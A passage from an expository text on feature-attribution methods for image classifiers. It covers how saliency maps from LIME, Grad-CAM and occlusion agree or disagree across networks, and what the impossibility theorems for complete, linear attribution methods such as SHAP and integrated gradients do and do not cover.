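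They then made maps with LIME, Grad-CAM and a method that hides pixels at several scales. They trained ten versions of each type of network and compared their maps, then averaged the ten maps and compared the averages between types. Maps usually agreed within a type, but agreement between types was generally weak, even when the networks predicted the ratings equally well.

The agreement within a type is less impressive than it sounds, because all ten versions shared the same pretrained network and differed only in a small component added on top. The weak agreement between types could mean that the maps are unfaithful, or that the networks reach similar predictions from different parts of the picture. In the second case, every map could be correct for its own network, so the disagreement needn't worry someone debugging a particular classifier. It would still be a problem for someone who wants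 to know what people look at, because good predictions give no reason to trust one network's map over another's.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that some explanation methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorems apply to methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, provided the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. A complete method's credits add up to the whole change in score. (Gupta and colleagues use "complete" for something else.) Completeness and linearity are the conditions called efficiency and additivity in the discussion of Shapley values.

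Two classifiers can respond in opposite ways to a small change in a region even when the region gets the same credit for both. Suppose a picture has a single region with a brightness of 0.6, and both classifiers give the picture a score of 0.7, which falls to 0.1 when the region is blacked out. Any complete method must then give the region a credit of 0.6, the drop in score. But the first classifier's score might rise steadily with brightness, while the second's might peak at a brightness of 0.5 and be falling at 0.6. Making the region slightly brighter would then raise the first score and lower the second.

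The theorems cover methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along the path from the fill to the picture. Because they cover SHAP, they also cover KernelSHAP once it has enough masks to reach the Shapley values. They do not cover LIME, RISE or plain gradients, whose credits need not add up to the change in score.

LIME has much the same problem, even though the theorems don't cover it. In the example with one region, an unpenalised LIME surrogate would also give a credit of 0.6 for both classifiers, because it too only compares the region with its fill.

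Defenders of masking can reply that the theorems concern a different question. A credit of 0.6 correctly predicts what happens when someone blacks out the region, and fails only to predict what happens when the region changes a little. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest choosing a concrete question and querying the model directly to answer it. For example, a user who wants to know whether brightening the region raises the score can brighten it and run the classifier once more.
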